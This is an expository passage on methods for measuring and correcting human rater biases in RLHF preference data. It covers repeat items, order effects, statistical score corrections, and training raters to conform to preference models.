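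Hidden repeats are more useful when the second showing differs in a planned way, because a repeat alone cannot show why a choice changed. Swapping the positions of the responses tests for a position effect, while placing some repeats early and others late can reveal drift. For example, if raters choose the shorter response in 50 per cent of pairs at first and 58 per cent when the same pairs return an hour later, their preference for shorter responses may have grown. Familiarity with the responses could also explain the change, so some raters should see each pair for the first time late in the session.

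If one comparison in ten is a repeat, the project collects labels on about a tenth fewer different pairs. Using repeats to exclude raters is riskier. Suppose a typical rater gives the same verdict 68 per cent of the time, as in the small three-day retest. A rule that excludes anyone who changes their mind on at least three of five repeats would remove about one typical rater in five by chance. Excluding raters could also change whose views the data represents. In the harm ratings studied by Ghafouri and colleagues, the raters they classed as more consistent gave higher harm scores on average than the others.

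### Correcting scores after a session

If the order of the items is known, it may be possible to correct scores afterwards. Wang and Pananjady developed a method for raters who judge each item against those they have already seen. They tested their assumptions by showing people circles one at a time and asking where each ranked by size within the whole set. In one test, 25 people saw five large circles and then the same five sizes again. The average rating fell from 7.94 to 6.78 on a ten-point scale, as people had learned that large circles were normal in this set.

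The correction rebuilds the ranking one item at a time. If a rater has no other knowledge, the method assumes that the t-th item receives a score of about r/(t + 1), where r is its rank among the items so far, counting from the bottom. Suppose five circles appear in an order that makes their true ranks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2. The expected scores are

1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 2/6

The last circle gets a lower score than the first even though it is larger. The correction treats 2/6 as "second smallest of five" and inserts the last circle just above the first, which restores the true ranking. Of 50 people who saw circles in this order, 25 correctly remembered that the last was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had still scored it no higher than the first.

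The correction improved on the raw scores for the order above. When people saw ten circles, it helped only with a suitable setting for *prior size*, the number of items a rater has in effect seen before starting. When different people saw five circles in every possible order, the raw scores were already quite accurate and the correction made them worse, especially with a small prior size.

For preference data, that last result suggests that the correction can do harm when a project has already balanced the order. Raters have also read a great deal of text before their first session, which implies a large prior size, and the method changes scores less when the prior size is larger. It applies to scores, not pairwise choices, and requires a record of the order in which each rater worked. Wang and Pananjady advise against using it automatically and suggest looking again when the raw and corrected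 rankings disagree.

### Modelling the other items on the screen

Other statistical methods try to remove the influence that items judged together have on one another's ratings. One is the model in which raters of LinkedIn comments sometimes rank the whole group. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, note that this model does not allow for differences between raters or between items, so a rater's strictness could look like an effect of the group.

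Ito and Kashima studied a related effect when people score one text on several qualities at once. A rater impressed by the grammar may also give a generous score for organisation. This could affect preference projects that collect separate scores for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity on one screen. The researchers had people rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles on five qualities, either one quality at a time or all together. Their models, which estimate how scores for different qualities influence each other, predicted the one-at-a-time ratings better than a standard model did.

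The ratings collected one quality at a time served as the unbiased reference, but they were not entirely free of the same influence, since many people rated several qualities on different days. For the reviews, they also cost twice as much: the researchers offered 25,000 single-quality tasks at $0.02 each, or $500, compared with 5,000 combined tasks at $0.05 each, or $250. A project could collect separate ratings for a small sample, use them to fit the correction and apply it to the rest.

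A correction can fail because its assumption does not hold for the dataset. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, gave less weight to people who had labelled many items, which helps if those people are less accurate. In a dataset where they were, using two labels per item, the accuracy of the aggregated labels rose from 76.9 to 80.9 per cent. In another, where the number of items people labelled was almost unrelated to their accuracy, it fell from 88.2 to 88.0 per cent. Checking the assumption requires correct answers, which preference data seldom has.

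### Training raters to fit the model

Developers can try to make people's choices fit the statistical model instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Participants learned how many points each event was worth, then chose the better of two clips.

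The researchers steered people towards one of two rules for choosing the better clip. Under the *partial return* rule, it is the one that collects more points, and under the *regret* rule, it is the one whose moves are closer to the best available. For example, someone who wins the lottery does well by the first rule but badly by the second, because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

Showing the relevant totals beside each clip moved choices towards the intended rule, and so did teaching people to calculate them. Changing only the question had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards partial return, but asking which path reflected better decision-making did not move them significantly towards regret.

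Such training can also go wrong. When people learned the regret rule on one kind of grid and applied it to another, their choices fitted the rule no better than those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training had tired the trained group. In a version with random events, a question written to encourage a third rule also moved people towards regret. In one experiment, people trained on partial return followed it more closely, but the reward function learned from their choices performed worse than one learned from the choices of untrained people.

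Each group had only nine or ten people, except for the display of totals, which had about 40 per group. None of the experiments used text or tried to reduce order effects. A version for preference labels might teach raters to compare each pair with a written standard instead of the previous pair. Its effect on carry-over is unknown, and the worked examples in the training would themselves be a context shared by all raters.

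A more basic objection is that such training shapes the preferences it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that it changes how people express their preferences, not their underlying values. That is plausible in the grid experiments, where the researchers had told participants what everything was worth. But when raters choose between two explanations of the tides, researchers know the raters' values only through their choices. If training makes raters choose concise answers more often, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the raters have learned to express an existing taste or acquired a new one.

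Wu gives reasons to take the objection seriously. If people construct many of their preferences while answering, there may be no settled preference for the training to leave unchanged. Wu also cites experiments in which people who had been misled about which face they had chosen later chose differently. But the same idea weakens the case for untrained raters, because an ordinary screen and queue also influence the preferences they construct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues partly accept this point, describing human feedback as closer to a survey response than to a measurement of a fixed quantity.

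The dispute matters less when rater training helps raters check facts than when it tells them how much to value brevity or warmth. One practical test would be to train one language model on labels from trained raters and another on labels from untrained raters, then let people who had not been raters use both for several weeks. If they preferred the first model, the rater training would have improved the labels for the people the model is meant to serve. If they did not, a better fit to the Bradley-Terry model would be a poor reason to keep the rater training.
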